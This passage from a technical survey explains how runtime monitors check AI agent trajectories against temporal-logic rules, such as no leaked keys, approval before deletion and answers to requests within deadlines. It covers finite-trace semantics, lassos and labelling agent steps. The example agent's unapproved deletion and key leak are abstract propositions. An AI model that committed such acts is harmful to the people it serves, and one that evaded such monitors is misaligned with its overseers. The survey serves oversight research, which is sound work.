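| 1 | {req} | F ans ∧ R | F≤2 ans ∧ D |
| 2 | {} | F ans ∧ R | F≤1 ans ∧ D |
| 3 | {ok} | F ans ∧ R | F≤0 ans ∧ D |
| 4 | {del, ans} | R | D |
| 5 | {req} | F ans ∧ R | F≤2 ans ∧ D |
| 6 | {} | F ans ∧ R | F≤1 ans ∧ D |
| 7 | {leak} | F ans ∧ R | F≤0 ans ∧ D |
| 8 | {} | F ans ∧ R | false |

The run violates D at step 8, while R is still open. An answer at step 9 would meet the open obligation in R but could not undo the violation of D.

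D is a safety property because it has a deadline. Heim and Dimitrova, in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, likewise treat bounded operators as a syntactic extension of Safety LTL, a fragment of LTL that expresses only safety properties.

A rule that sets a real-time deadline for a response is a safety property only if time keeps advancing past every limit. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, writes that bounded response "has many characteristics of safety", and he defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Without that condition, if a rule allows ten minutes for an answer, a trace could have infinitely many steps in the first nine minutes and no answer at any of them. That trace breaks the rule, but it has no bad prefix, because after each of its finite prefixes there is still time to answer.

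Similarly, a deadline counted in steps works only if steps keep coming. If a tool call hangs after step 6 of the example run, the trace stops growing, and the residual of D remains F≤1 ans ∧ D even if the customer waits for hours. An engineer can prevent this by having a timer add a step to the trace every minute, though the deadline then counts minutes as well as actions.

### Ways to evaluate a run that has stopped

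Some rules have no natural deadline, but people usually want a result for every open formula when a run ends. One option is to treat the finite trace as complete. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* studies this version of LTL, called LTLf, which researchers in planning and business processes already used. LTLf has the same formulas as LTL. On a trace of n steps, F φ holds at step i if φ holds at some step from i to n, and G φ holds at i if φ holds at every step from i to n. X φ holds at i if there is a step i + 1 and φ holds there. For φ U ψ, the step at which ψ holds must come no later than n.

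The last step needs special treatment. At step 8 of a complete eight-step trace, X ok and X ¬ok are both false because there is no step 9. Negation therefore no longer passes through next: ¬X ok is true at step 8 and X ¬ok is false. This X is the strong next. The weak next, written N here, is defined by N φ = ¬X ¬φ and means that if there is a next step, φ holds at it. The expansion laws for finite traces need both:

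- F p = p ∨ X F p
- G p = p ∧ N G p

With a strong next in the second law, G ¬leak would be false on every finite trace, including those without a leak.

A monitor based on progression can compute the LTLf result from its residual. When the run stops, the monitor replaces each outermost F and U formula with false and each outermost G formula with true. At step 8, F ans ∧ R becomes false ∧ true, which is false. If the rules contain X or N, the monitor must also record which operator produced each part of the residual, because ordinary progression removes both in the same way.

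LTLf also distinguishes strong until from weak until, which produce the same monitor verdicts during the run. If an agent only reads files, never gets approval and then stops, ¬del U ok is false under LTLf and ¬del W ok is true.

Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, consider finite traces that might have continued. They had hardware in mind, where a simulation stops after a while or a reset cuts off whatever the circuit was doing. Some engineers want a test to run until it has met every obligation. Others want to excuse an obligation that is open only because the test was too short. Eisner and colleagues didn't want users to have to replace U with W in a specification just because they were running a simulation, so they put the difference into the evaluation:

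- The weak view accepts a formula if nothing has gone wrong with it yet.
- The strong view accepts a formula only if the trace already contains everything needed to establish it.
- The neutral view is the ordinary finite-trace evaluation, as in LTLf.

The weak and strong views differ on the empty trace, which is all that remains after the last step. It satisfies every formula in the weak view and none in the strong view. Negation switches between the two views, so ¬φ holds weakly exactly when φ does not hold strongly. At step 8 of the example run, F done and ¬F done therefore both hold weakly, and neither holds strongly. Any formula that holds strongly also holds neutrally, and any that holds neutrally also holds weakly.

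Eisner and colleagues prove that a formula fails in the weak view exactly when the trace is an informative bad prefix for it. The weak view therefore misses the same conflicts as a monitor that relies on informative prefixes. For example, after a leak, the two contradictory reporting rules require F report ∧ G ¬report, which still holds in the weak view although no continuation can satisfy it.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, avoid this with RV-LTL, a four-verdict logic that combines LTLf's style of evaluation with LTL₃. RV-LTL returns the LTL₃ verdict if it is conclusive. Otherwise, it evaluates the prefix as a complete trace and returns "possibly true" or "possibly false". The longer version of the paper, *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), changes "possibly" to "presumably". Because RV-LTL checks LTL₃ first, it returns true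 for X true at the last step, where LTLf returns false even though every continuation makes the formula true.

Here are the results for the five example properties if the run stops after step 4 or after step 8.

| Run stops after | Formula | Weak view | Neutral view (LTLf) | Strong view | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | G ¬leak | true | true | false | presumably true |
| Step 4 | F done | true | false | false | presumably false |
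| Step 4 | ¬del U ok | true | true | true | true |
| Step 4 | G(req → F ans) | true | true | false | presumably true |
| Step 4 | G(req → F≤3 ans) | true | true | false | presumably true |
| Step 8 | G ¬leak | false | false | false | false |
| Step 8 | F done | true | false | false | presumably false |
| Step 8 | ¬del U ok | true | true | true | true |
| Step 8 | G(req → F ans) | true | false | false | presumably false |
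| Step 8 | G(req → F≤3 ans) | false | false | false | false |

At step 8, the neutral view returns false for both a leaked key and an unfinished task. RV-LTL distinguishes them because more steps could complete the task but could not undo the leak. The strong view is too strict for most agent rules because it rejects every G formula on every finite trace.

The neutral view can also treat a deadline as missed before it arrives. If the run stops after step 6, the customer's second request has waited only one of the three permitted steps. G(req → F≤3 ans) is still false under LTLf, because the trace contains no answer to that request and no further steps. RV-LTL returns "presumably false" for the same trace.

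RV-LTL's two middle verdicts, "presumably true" and "presumably false", have misleading names because they don't estimate what is likely. In a run that completes its task at step 9, F done is "presumably false" from step 1 through step 8, and an unanswered request gets the same verdict after one step as after a million. The two verdicts are more useful as a record of whether anything is outstanding.

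### Always eventually on a finite trace

Some formulas mean something different on a finite trace. On an infinite trace, G F p means that p holds infinitely often, and F G p means that p holds forever from some step onwards. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace both mean only that p holds at the last step.

On a trace of n steps, G F p and F G p are each true exactly when p holds at step n. If G F p is true, then F p holds at step n, and since no later step exists, p must hold at step n. Conversely, if p holds at step n, then F p holds at every step, so G F p is true. F G p requires p to hold from some step through step n, so p must hold at step n, and holding at that step alone is enough.

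Suppose a company writes G F ans to require that an agent keep answering customers. On a finite trace, this formula is true exactly when the last step is an answer. An agent that answers a thousand questions and then closes its log file therefore fails, while an agent that ignores everyone until it sends one answer at the last step passes. The response rule G(req → F ans) avoids this problem because the implication separates its G from its F. It still requires that every request get an answer by the end of the trace.

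### Does it matter that agent runs end?

Caution about infinite traces is arguably unnecessary for agents. A customer-service session closes after minutes or hours, and a request still unanswered by then has failed by any ordinary standard. LTLf gives that result directly. Amjad and colleagues' argument for infinite traces assumes that the behaviour continues, which fits an operating system better than a support session.

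The objection is right about complete logs, but it does not help while the agent is still working, because no step is marked as the last. If G(req → F ans) is re-evaluated under LTLf after each step of the example run, it is false at steps 1 to 3, true at step 4 and false again from step 5 onwards. An operator who relied on these values would get an alarm every time a customer asked a question. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues, who use finite-trace logic in ContrAgent, add the four verdicts and make the current ones final only when the session ends.

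Even at the end, it matters why the run stopped. The same eight sets could come from an agent that declared itself finished, reached its step limit, or was stopped when its operator shut down the computer. In the first case, the agent gave up its chance to complete the task. In the second, it might have completed the task at step 9. LTLf evaluates only the sets, so it returns false for F done in every case. Eisner and colleagues distinguish a maximal path, whose last state has no successor, from a truncated path, which was cut short. LTLf suits maximal paths, but a run that stops at its step limit is truncated.

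An engineer can record the difference in the trace. Let the proposition end hold when the agent or the customer closes the session, but not when the budget runs out. The company can then replace F done with

¬end U done,

which requires the agent to complete the task before the session closes or at the same step. A trace in which end holds and done has not yet held is a bad prefix, so an agent that gives up produces an ordinary violation with an ordinary violation step. If the budget runs out first, end never holds and the formula stays open. For responses, the corresponding rule is G(req → (¬end U ans)).

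A monitor needs a reliable signal that the trace has ended, and either finite-trace or infinite-trace logic can use one, so the choice between them is less fundamental than it looks. De Giacomo and Vardi translate every LTLf formula into an LTL formula with one extra proposition, Tail, which holds for as long as the finite trace lasts and never afterwards. For example, F done becomes F(Tail ∧ done), together with a formula that fixes the behaviour of Tail. A monitor can then detect that the original trace is over at the first step where Tail is false.

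### How agent monitors report an open obligation

ContrAgent keeps a response rule active while the required action is outstanding. When the session is about to end, it prompts the agent to take the missing action and marks the contract as failed if the agent still does not. The prompt gives the agent a chance to correct an oversight, such as a refund without a confirmation, but it cannot help if the agent has no budget left to act.

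Anulum's *Temporal-Logic Trajectory Monitor*, the documentation for a monitor in the Director-AI library, describes a simpler procedure. During a run, report() returns violated, satisfied or inconclusive. At the end, the developer calls finalize(), which counts every unmet F or U as a violation and every unbroken G as satisfied. One built-in rule requires some verification to follow every tool call. If a run hits its limit after a tool call but before the verifier runs, finalize() reports that the agent violated the rule.

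Both tools give a usable answer for sessions that really are over, but they use the same word for two situations. A list of violations might contain both a leaked key, which no further step could have put right, and an unfinished task that needed one more step. If the customer writes again the next day and the agent resumes the same session, the leak is still a violation, but the task may get done. The verdict of "violated" for F done would then have to be withdrawn, even though that verdict is supposed to be permanent.

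The label "unmet at the horizon" avoids that contradiction. A report for the example run could state that F done was unmet at step 8, when the budget ran out, and that G(req → F ans) was unmet at step 8 with a request open since step 5. An engineer can then tell how many steps the agent had and why the run ended. The company may still treat an unmet task as a failed test, refuse to pay for it or restart the agent. Those decisions are about acceptable delay and don't require claiming that the task could never have been finished.

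### False alarms and delay

An operator who has to act on open obligations needs to choose a horizon. Suppose 1,000 agents each work on one task. Fifty are stuck and will never finish. Each of the other 950 is healthy and has a 10% chance of finishing at each step, so its chance of being unfinished after n steps is 0.9ⁿ. The table shows the average result of flagging every agent that has not finished by the horizon.

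| Horizon | Healthy agents flagged | Stuck agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are stuck | Total steps spent on stuck agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 331 | 50 | 13% | 500 |
| 20 steps | 115 | 50 | 30% | 1,000 |
| 30 steps | 40 | 50 | 55% | 1,500 |
| 50 steps | 5 | 50 | 91% | 2,500 |

Every report of "not done by step 10" is true, including the 331 about healthy agents. The error is to conclude that those healthy agents will never finish. A later horizon makes this error rarer, by about a factor of ten for every 22 extra steps in this example, but no horizon eliminates it. A later horizon also lets stuck agents use up more steps before they are reported.

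Real tasks are less regular. If the tasks that remain unfinished tend to be the hard ones, the chance of finishing falls as the run goes on, and waiting longer removes fewer false alarms than in the table. The right horizon also depends on what the operator does next. An unnecessary reminder in the agent's prompt does little harm, so the operator can add one at step 10. Stopping the agent discards its work, so that may have to wait until step 50.

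A single horizon for the whole run works badly for rules about requests. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two kinds of request, one arriving at every even step and the other at every odd step. Each request is answered one step later. Wherever the trace ends, the latest request is still open, so finite-trace evaluation always reports a violation even though the system answers promptly.

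A team can reduce this problem by requiring a minimum number of observed steps after each request. If the minimum is three and the example run stops after step 6, the monitor reports that the request from step 5 is too recent to judge. If the run stops after step 8, the monitor reports the request as unmet. The minimum applies only to the report at the end, so if the run continued, an answer at step 9 would still satisfy the rule.

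### Learning the limit from earlier waits

Bartocci and colleagues replace the fixed limit with one taken from the trace. For each formula and each step, their counting semantics computes the fewest further steps that could show the formula to be true and the fewest that could show it to be false. Either value is ∞ if only an infinite continuation would show that result, or a dash if no continuation could.

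In the example run, F ans at step 1 has the pair (3, –) because the answer comes three steps later, and nothing can then make the formula false. The request at step 5 is still unanswered when the trace ends. The earliest possible answer is at step 9, four steps after the request, so the pair for F ans at step 5 is (4, ∞). The monitor compares this 4 with the longest successful wait earlier in the trace, which is 3. Because 4 is greater, G(req → F ans) is presumably false. If the run had stopped after step 7, the earliest possible answer would have been at step 8. That wait of three steps would not have exceeded the longest earlier wait, so the verdict would have been presumably true.

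The verdict changes at step 8, which is also where G(req → F≤3 ans) is violated. The two coincide because the first answer happened to take exactly three steps, so the monitor inferred from the trace the same limit that the company wrote into its rule. Later steps can still reverse the prediction, but not the violation of the written deadline.

Unlike RV-LTL, this method can distinguish a system that has stopped responding from one that the observer interrupted. It also gives the intuitive answer in the example with two alternating kinds of request, where each open request has waited no longer than usual. Bartocci and colleagues support the method with small worked examples rather than measurements on real systems, and some of the examples count against it.

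One weakness of this limit is that good past performance makes it stricter. If the agent had answered the first customer immediately, the longest earlier wait would be zero, and the second request would count as presumably unanswered after a single step. An agent that once took 200 steps to reply could take 200 steps again without changing the verdict. Before the first answer, there is no earlier wait to compare with. Bartocci and colleagues suggest using a database of earlier traces, which would provide a comparison for the first request and reduce the influence of one unusual run.

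The verdict can also depend on how the rule is written. G(F r ∨ F g), G F(r ∨ g) and G F r ∨ G F g are equivalent on infinite traces, but on one of the example traces the method returns "presumably false" for the first two and "presumably true" for the third. An operator can avoid relying on such a prediction by having the monitor report how long requests have waited. For the example run, it would report that the open request has gone three steps without an answer and that the only earlier request waited three steps for its answer.

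## What does a lasso-shaped trace let a monitor conclude?

After eight steps of the example run, F done is still undecided, because the agent could complete its task at any later step. Someone who knew the rest of the run could decide it. The easiest infinite future to describe is one in which the same few steps repeat forever.

A lasso is an infinite trace that consists of a finite stem u followed by a finite, non-empty loop v repeated forever:

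u·v^ω = u v v v …

For example, the stem could be steps 1 to 4 of the example run, and the loop could be {req}, {}. In the resulting trace, the agent answers the first request, and then customers keep asking questions that nobody answers. A program can store the whole infinite trace as six sets and the position where the loop starts. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) uses this representation in a tool that infers temporal rules from examples of good and bad behaviour.

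The same trace can be split into a stem and a loop in many ways. Moving the first {req} of the loop into the stem gives a stem of five sets and the loop {}, {req}. The choice doesn't affect whether a formula holds, because the infinite trace stays the same.

### Why model checkers look for lassos

Lassos matter in model checking because, as *Tighter Construction of Tight Büchi Automata* recalls, a system with finitely many states that violates an LTL formula always has a lasso-shaped violation. To see why, run the system alongside a Büchi automaton for the formula's negation:

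1. On a violating run, the automaton passes through accepting states infinitely often.
2. There are only finitely many pairs of a system state and an automaton state, so some pair with an accepting state occurs more than once.
3. Let u be the part of the run before one occurrence of this pair, and v the part from there to the next occurrence. After v, the system is back in the state where v began, so it can go through v again, any number of times.
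4. The automaton passes through an accepting state in every round, so it accepts u·v^ω. The lasso therefore violates the formula.

This lasso may differ from the original violating run, but the system permits both.

Bounded model checking, which Biere and others introduced in 1999, searches for such violations with a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that satisfy a propositional formula. Given a bound k, the solver looks for a violation of at most k steps, which may include a jump from the last state back to an earlier one. Mufid, Adzkiya and Abate (2019), in *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions*, explain that if the solver finds nothing, the model checker increases k and tries again. If the solver still finds nothing when k reaches a value called the completeness threshold, this proves that the system has no violation. In practice,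 people run the search until the problem becomes too hard for the solver.

The jump back is essential for liveness properties, because only an infinite run can refute them.

### Evaluating a formula on a lasso

On the example lasso, the traces from steps 5, 7 and 9 onwards are identical. A formula without past operators therefore has the same truth value at all these steps, and a program needs to compute it only once. *Languages With Decidable Learning* (Krogmeier and Madhusudan, 2023) accordingly defines the meaning of LTL on a lasso using only the positions of u and v. If there are n of these positions, position i leads to i + 1, except that position n leads back to |u| + 1, the start of the loop.

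The program fills in a table with a row for each subformula and a column for each position, starting with the shortest subformulas. Propositions, ¬, ∧, ∨ and X only require looking up values that the program already has. The other temporal operators use their expansion laws, which become circular inside the loop. Write x₅ and x₆ for the values of F done at positions 5 and 6. Since done holds at neither position, the expansion law only requires that

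x₅ = x₆ and x₆ = x₅.

The two equations are satisfied if both values are true or if both are false. F done is true only if done holds at some step, and it never does, so both values are false. For G ¬leak, the law gives the same two equations because ¬leak holds at both positions, but here both values are true because no step breaks the rule.

The strong until operator is the least fixpoint of its expansion law, the solution with the fewest true values, while the always operator is the greatest fixpoint of its own law. Weak until obeys the same law as strong until but is its greatest fixpoint.

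To compute α U β, the program first sets its value x to false at every position of the loop and then goes backwards around the loop twice:

```
repeat twice:
    for i from n down to |u| + 1:
        x[i] := β[i] or (α[i] and x[next(i)])
for i from |u| down to 1:
    x[i] := β[i] or (α[i] and x[i + 1])
```

For G α, it starts with true and uses the update x[i] := α[i] and x[next(i)].

For example, one pass is not enough to evaluate F ans on the loop {ans}, {}. In the first pass, the program sets position 6 to false because ans does not hold there and position 5, which follows it in the loop, still has its initial value, false. The program then sets position 5 to true because ans holds there. In the second pass, it sets position 6 to true because position 5 is now true.

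A third pass would change nothing. A trace goes through the entire loop from its first position before returning there, so the first pass gives that position its correct value. The second pass starts from this value and corrects the others.

Here are the results for the example lasso. The last two columns are the loop.

| Subformula | 1 {req} | 2 {} | 3 {ok} | 4 {del, ans} | 5 {req} | 6 {} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
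| G ¬leak | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| F done | false | false | false | false | false | false |
| ¬del U ok | true | true | true | false | false | false |
| F ans | true | true | true | true | false | false |
| req → F ans | true | true | true | true | false | true |
| G(req → F ans) | false | false | false | false | false | false |

The formulas G ¬leak and ¬del U ok hold at position 1, and so for the whole trace, while F done and G(req → F ans) fail.

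F done and G(req → F ans) are liveness properties, so a monitor reading the same trace one step at a time could never report either as violated. The program can find them false because the lasso specifies every future step.

G F p and F G p also differ on a lasso, whereas on a finite trace both mean that p holds at the last step. On a lasso, G F p holds if p is true somewhere in the loop, and F G p holds if p is true throughout it. If the loop is {ans}, {}, the agent answers at every other step forever, so G F ans is true and F G ans is false.

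Past operators need extra care because a position in the loop can have a different past each time the loop repeats. In the example lasso, "there was an answer at the previous step" is true at step 5, which follows the answer at step 4, but false at step 7. The program can move copies of the loop into the stem until the different pasts no longer affect the result. More deeply nested past operators can require more copies.

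### How much work the evaluation takes

The program makes at most |u| + 2|v| updates for each subformula, so its running time is proportional to the length of the formula times the number of stored positions. Checking a rule with 20 subformulas on a lasso of 1,000 positions takes at most 40,000 updates.

This is fast enough for monitoring an agent, so the finer complexity results are mainly of theoretical interest. In *Model Checking a Path (Preliminary Report)*, Markey and Schnoebelen (2003) showed how to convert any lasso and formula, even one with past operators, into a finite trace and a formula with the same answer. Later researchers asked whether many processors could share the work, which is difficult because each value depends on the value at the next position.

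Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012), in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds*, give a parallel method for checking finite traces against a formula. They turn the formula and the trace into a Boolean circuit. The part of the circuit for a single until can be drawn without crossing wires, and fast parallel algorithms exist for such circuits, but nested untils can force wires to cross. Their method therefore starts with the propositions and merges an operator into its neighbours as soon as the values of one of the operator's arguments are known. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically.

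Feng, Lohrey and Quaas (2014) report in *Path Checking for MTL and TPTL over Data Words* that checking an LTL formula on a lasso has the same upper bound as on a finite trace, the class AC¹(LogDCFL). Problems in this class have fast parallel algorithms. The best known lower bound is NC¹, the complexity of evaluating a Boolean expression. Bundala and Ouaknine (2013) explain in *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking* that this gap is hard to close because any better upper bound for finite traces would also give a faster algorithm for a class of circuits that researchers have already studied.

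The result depends on which operators formulas may use. Bundala and Ouaknine prove that allowing exclusive or as a basic operator makes the problem P-complete, so an efficient parallel method probably does not exist. Exclusive or adds no expressive power, but rewriting it with ∧, ∨ and ¬ repeats both arguments, so a nested formula can become exponentially longer.

How a program stores the trace matters even more. Feng and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the trace is in a compressed form that builds long sequences by joining shorter ones. A 30-line description can then represent a trace of several hundred million steps, and no known method avoids the time this expansion takes in the worst case.

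### Why a recurring residual decides nothing

A progression-based monitor that looks for the loop in its residuals cannot decide the verdict from a repeated residual alone. On the example lasso, progression leaves both G ¬leak and F done unchanged after every step, yet G ¬leak holds and F done fails.

Even for a single formula, the same recurring residual can occur with either answer. In the next table, R is G(req → F ans), and every trace begins with steps 1 to 4 of the example run.

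| Formula | Loop from step 5 | Residual after steps 6, 8, 10 and so on | Value on the lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬leak | {req}, {} | G ¬leak | true |
| F done | {req}, {} | F done | false |
| R | {req}, {} | F ans ∧ R | false |
| R | {ans}, {req} | F ans ∧ R | true |

With the loop {ans}, {req}, every request is answered one step later, but the residual still contains F ans because the monitor always checks it just after a new request. With the loop {req}, {}, the residual contains F ans because no request is ever answered.

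The correctness theorem for progression cannot distinguish these cases. If the residual of a formula ψ after v is ψ itself, the theorem implies only that v followed by v^ω satisfies ψ if and only if v^ω does, which is trivial because the two traces are the same.

The monitor also has to check what happens to each obligation within a round. When the round is {ans}, {req}, each answer meets the obligation F ans, and the next request creates a new one. When the round is {req}, {}, the obligation stays unmet for a whole round, so it will stay unmet in every later round.

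### Proofs for a lasso

An engineer who learns that G(req → F ans) is false on a lasso still has to find out why. Basin, Bhatt and Traytel, in *Optimal Proofs for LTL on Lasso Words*, developed a method for explaining the lassos that model checkers produce. It returns a proof tree that follows the structure of the formula. For the example lasso, the proof is short:

1. There is no answer at step 5 or step 6. These two steps are the whole loop, so F ans fails at step 5.
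2. There is a request at step 5, so req → F ans fails there.
3. Therefore G(req → F ans) fails at step 1.

Francalanza and Cini's proofs use only a finite trace, so they could not include the first of these statements. Basin and colleagues add rules that let a proof stop after a complete round of the loop. They show that their system is sound and complete, so every formula can be proved either true or false on any lasso.

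There are often several proofs. For example, in the trace {req}, {}, {del} followed by {} forever, the agent deletes a file and nobody ever approves anything. There are two ways to show that this trace violates ¬del U ok.

| Reason | What the proof uses | Statements in the proof | Latest step used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion has no earlier approval | no ok at steps 1 to 3, del at step 3 | 6 | 3 |
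| Approval never comes | no ok at steps 1 to 4, and step 4 repeats forever | 5 | 4 |

Basin and colleagues let the user choose how to rank proofs. If the user prefers the proof with the fewest statements, the result is the proof that approval never comes. An engineer would probably rather see the unapproved deletion, which a monitor could have reported at step 3, and can get that proof by preferring the one with the earliest final step.

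The algorithm builds the best proof for each formula from the best proofs for its parts. This works only if the preference order is monotone, meaning that improving a part of a proof never makes the whole proof worse. The running time is that of plain evaluation multiplied by |v| and by two factors that depend on the preference order.

Basin and colleagues tested their tool, Explanator, on lassos from the model checker NuSMV. One lasso had no stem and a loop of 280 positions. Minimizing the number of statements gave a proof with 11 statements, but it referred to position 642, in the third round of the loop. Preferring early positions gave a proof with 14 statements that went no further than position 82. An order that considered both criteria gave one with 11 statements that also stopped at position 82. For another formula, on a loop of 16 positions, even the best proof had 621 statements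 under all three orders.

*Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* reports that Yuan later found a flaw in the claim that the algorithm is correct. Yuan repaired the claim by restricting the preference orders further, and Herasimau then relaxed those restrictions and formally verified the corrected claim. Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel describe Explanator as an offline monitor because it processes a complete lasso. Its successor, Explanator2, produces explanations during a run.

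### When can a monitor treat a real run as a lasso?

When an agent returns to an earlier state, a monitor cannot conclude that the agent will keep repeating the same steps, because it may do something else next time. A model checker can treat the repeated state as an infinite loop because it only has to show that the system could behave badly, whereas a monitor has to determine what this particular run will do.

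Repeated labels are weak evidence of a loop. The example run contains {req}, {} at steps 1 and 2, followed by an approval, and again at steps 5 and 6, followed by a leak.

To infer an endless loop from an observed run, an engineer needs to establish three things:

- The complete state of the agent and its environment just before some step j is the same as it was just before an earlier step i.
- Each state fully determines what happens next, so there is no randomness and no new input from outside.
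- The propositions at a step depend only on the current state and what happens at that step.

If all three are true, step j must be the same as step i and lead to the same state. Step j + 1 is then the same as step i + 1, and so on forever. The stem is the first i − 1 sets, and the loop is sets i to j − 1. The third condition is necessary because a labelling function may use the whole trajectory. For instance, the proposition "this search has failed ten times" can become true while nothing else changes.

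Language-model agents rarely meet these conditions. Most add each action and its result to the model's context. Before the tenth attempt at a failing search, the context contains nine failures, which may lead the model to try something different. An agent that keeps only its most recent messages could return to exactly the same context, but its model usually samples its output at random, so it could still choose a different action.

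If such an agent has a 1% chance of leaving the loop in each round, independently of earlier rounds, the chance that it is still looping is 37% after 100 rounds and about 0.004% after 1,000. The chance that it loops forever is zero, so a monitor that predicted an endless loop would be wrong. The agent may still never finish its task, since it could get stuck somewhere else.

Even if an agent is deterministic and has a fixed-size context, a repeated agent state doesn't prove that the agent will loop forever. For example, suppose the agent's last task is to save a report in a database, but another program has locked the table. The agent gets an error, waits and tries again. The first nine attempts produce the same error and the same context. The lock expires before the tenth, so the agent saves the report and done holds. A monitor that compared only the agent's states would have found a repetition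 by the third attempt and wrongly declared F done false. The complete state never recurred, because it included the time left on the lock, which kept decreasing but wasn't visible to the agent or the monitor.

The conditions are easier to meet in a simulation where the engineer controls the tools, fixes the size of the agent's memory and turns off random sampling. They also hold trivially if a company closes a session for good. Nothing relevant can happen afterwards, so the rest of the trace is {} forever, and F done is false if the agent has not completed its task. This reasoning fails if the customer can reopen the session.

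This kind of check works better on ordinary programs. Jolt, a tool from 2011, compares a program's state at the start of successive iterations of a loop and reports an infinite loop if the state has not changed. It can do this because the relevant state is in the program's memory. If a loop increases a counter in every iteration, the states differ and Jolt doesn't report the loop, even if it never ends. An agent's growing context also makes the states differ, so the same comparison would miss an agent's loop.

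A looser comparison can still be useful for triggering a warning. If an agent has made the same tool call five times and received the same result each time, the operator can reasonably remind it to try another approach, even if the agent would have left the loop on its own.

### Monitoring under assumptions

An engineer who cannot prove that a loop will continue can still assume that it will. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) studied assumption-based runtime verification, in which the monitor also receives a model of how the system may behave. Kallwies notes in a dissertation on monitoring that knowledge about a system or its environment can often make the results more accurate.

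Let A be the set of infinite traces that the assumptions allow. After a finite trace u, the monitor considers only those continuations of u that are in A:

- If there are such continuations and none satisfies the formula, the formula is violated under the assumptions.
- If there are such continuations and all satisfy the formula, it is satisfied under the assumptions.
- If some satisfy it and others do not, the verdict is inconclusive.
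- If there are no such continuations, the run has refuted the assumptions.

With no assumptions, A contains every trace, and the verdicts are those of LTL₃. If A contains only one lasso, every formula has a conclusive verdict from the start. The table shows some possibilities after step 8 of the example run.

| Assumption | G(req → F ans) | F done |
|---|---|---|
| None | inconclusive | inconclusive |
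| No answer can be sent after step 8 | violated | inconclusive |
| Steps 7 and 8 repeat forever | violated | violated |
| The agent never stops answering, G F ans | satisfied | inconclusive |

The second row solves the problem of the engineer who knows that the agent has lost its only means of reply.

If the assumption is an LTL formula ψ, the monitor needs no new technique. A formula φ is violated under ψ exactly when the trace so far is a bad prefix for φ ∧ ψ but not for ψ alone. The monitor can therefore progress both formulas, but it also needs a satisfiability test to detect the conflict between an open request and a broken mail server, F ans ∧ G ¬ans.

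These verdicts are only as reliable as the assumptions. If the mail server recovers and the agent answers at step 9, the second assumption in the table was false, and the engineer must withdraw the verdict of "violated". A report should therefore state the assumption with the verdict, for example "G(req → F ans) is violated if the mail server never recovers".

An answer at step 9 refutes the assumption that no more answers can come, but no finite trace can refute G F ans, the assumption that there will always be another answer, even if it is false. If an engineer adopts G F ans at step 8, the monitor reports G(req → F ans) as satisfied and keeps doing so even if the agent answers no requests for the next million steps.

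## How do an agent's steps become propositions, and what does a wrong label do to the verdict?

A monitor's verdicts depend on how its builder divides the trajectory into steps and decides which propositions hold at each one.

### What counts as a step

A step could be a token (a word or part of a word), a message, a tool call, or a tool call with its result. Alamdari and colleagues point out that even one long answer can form a trace, if each sentence counts as an output and every sentence after the first has an empty input. Elkoussy and Perez record a step as a tool's name, arguments, result and position in the run.

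ContrAgent counts only the agent's own actions as steps, so a customer's message changes the context of the next action without adding a step. Xiao and colleagues can therefore use rules of the form G(trigger → X response) to require that the agent respond to a trigger with its very next action. If tool results were separate steps, no agent could obey such a rule after a tool call, because the next step would always be the result.

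The choice can change a verdict. In the example run, the customer's two requests and the supervisor's approval are not actions of the agent. If only the agent's actions count, and each incoming message is labelled at the action that follows it, the eight steps shrink to five:

{req}, {ok, del, ans}, {req}, {leak}, {}

The second request is now at step 3, so the deadline in G(req → F≤3 ans) falls at step 6. The agent did the same things in both traces, but the original trace violates the formula at step 8, while the shorter one ends before the deadline and leaves the formula open.

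Merging events into one step loses their order. If the first approval and the first deletion share a step, ¬del U ok holds even if the deletion came first. Dropping steps changes which step counts as "next". Kekatos and colleagues describe a recorded run of four calls that search a database, read an entry, confirm a deletion and carry it out. Their labelling keeps only the last two, so the deletion becomes the second step instead of the fourth.

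### Labels from code and labels from language models

Ordinary code can decide many propositions. ContrAgent has tests for whether the agent called a given tool, whether an argument or result matches a pattern, and whether the caller holds a permission. Other tests compare numbers, such as the amount of a refund or the number of calls to one tool so far. In the example run, del could mean that the agent called the deletion tool, and leak could mean that the text of an outgoing post matches the pattern of an access key.

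The monitor keeps its counters outside the formula. If the refund limit is $42 and the agent proposes $50, the labelling code compares the amounts and sets the corresponding proposition to false at that step. The formula therefore stays propositional, but the monitor receives only the truth value, not the arithmetic behind it. It treats "at most five calls" and "more than seven calls" as unrelated propositions, so Xiao and colleagues have to add the fact that they can't both be true when they check their rules for conflicts.

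These tests always give the same answer for the same record, but the record may lack the information needed to check a rule. For one benchmark, Xiao and colleagues left out policy rules that depend on facts in the company's database. Patterns also work badly for a proposition like "the customer was warned that the deletion is permanent", because an agent can phrase the warning in many ways.

A language model can label such facts. Alamdari and colleagues give the model a text and a proposition and ask whether the agent's action satisfies the proposition. The model checks whether the action uses the item or tool the proposition names or, if the proposition names an action, whether the agent is performing it. The prompt also includes worked examples for some propositions.

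Often the current step isn't enough to decide whether a label applies. "Yes, go ahead" approves a deletion only if the agent had just proposed one. ContrAgent has to search the earlier record to label a value as untrusted, such as an email address that appeared in a tool's result but not in the user's message.

### How accurate the labels are

Alamdari and colleagues tested six language models as labellers in three simulated environments. They compared the models' labels with labels computed from the environment's actual state.

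| Environment | The agent's task | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Use a thermometer in a science experiment | 0.98–0.99 |
| TextWorld | Cook a meal | 0.87–0.99 |
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver packages by truck | 0.77–0.79 |

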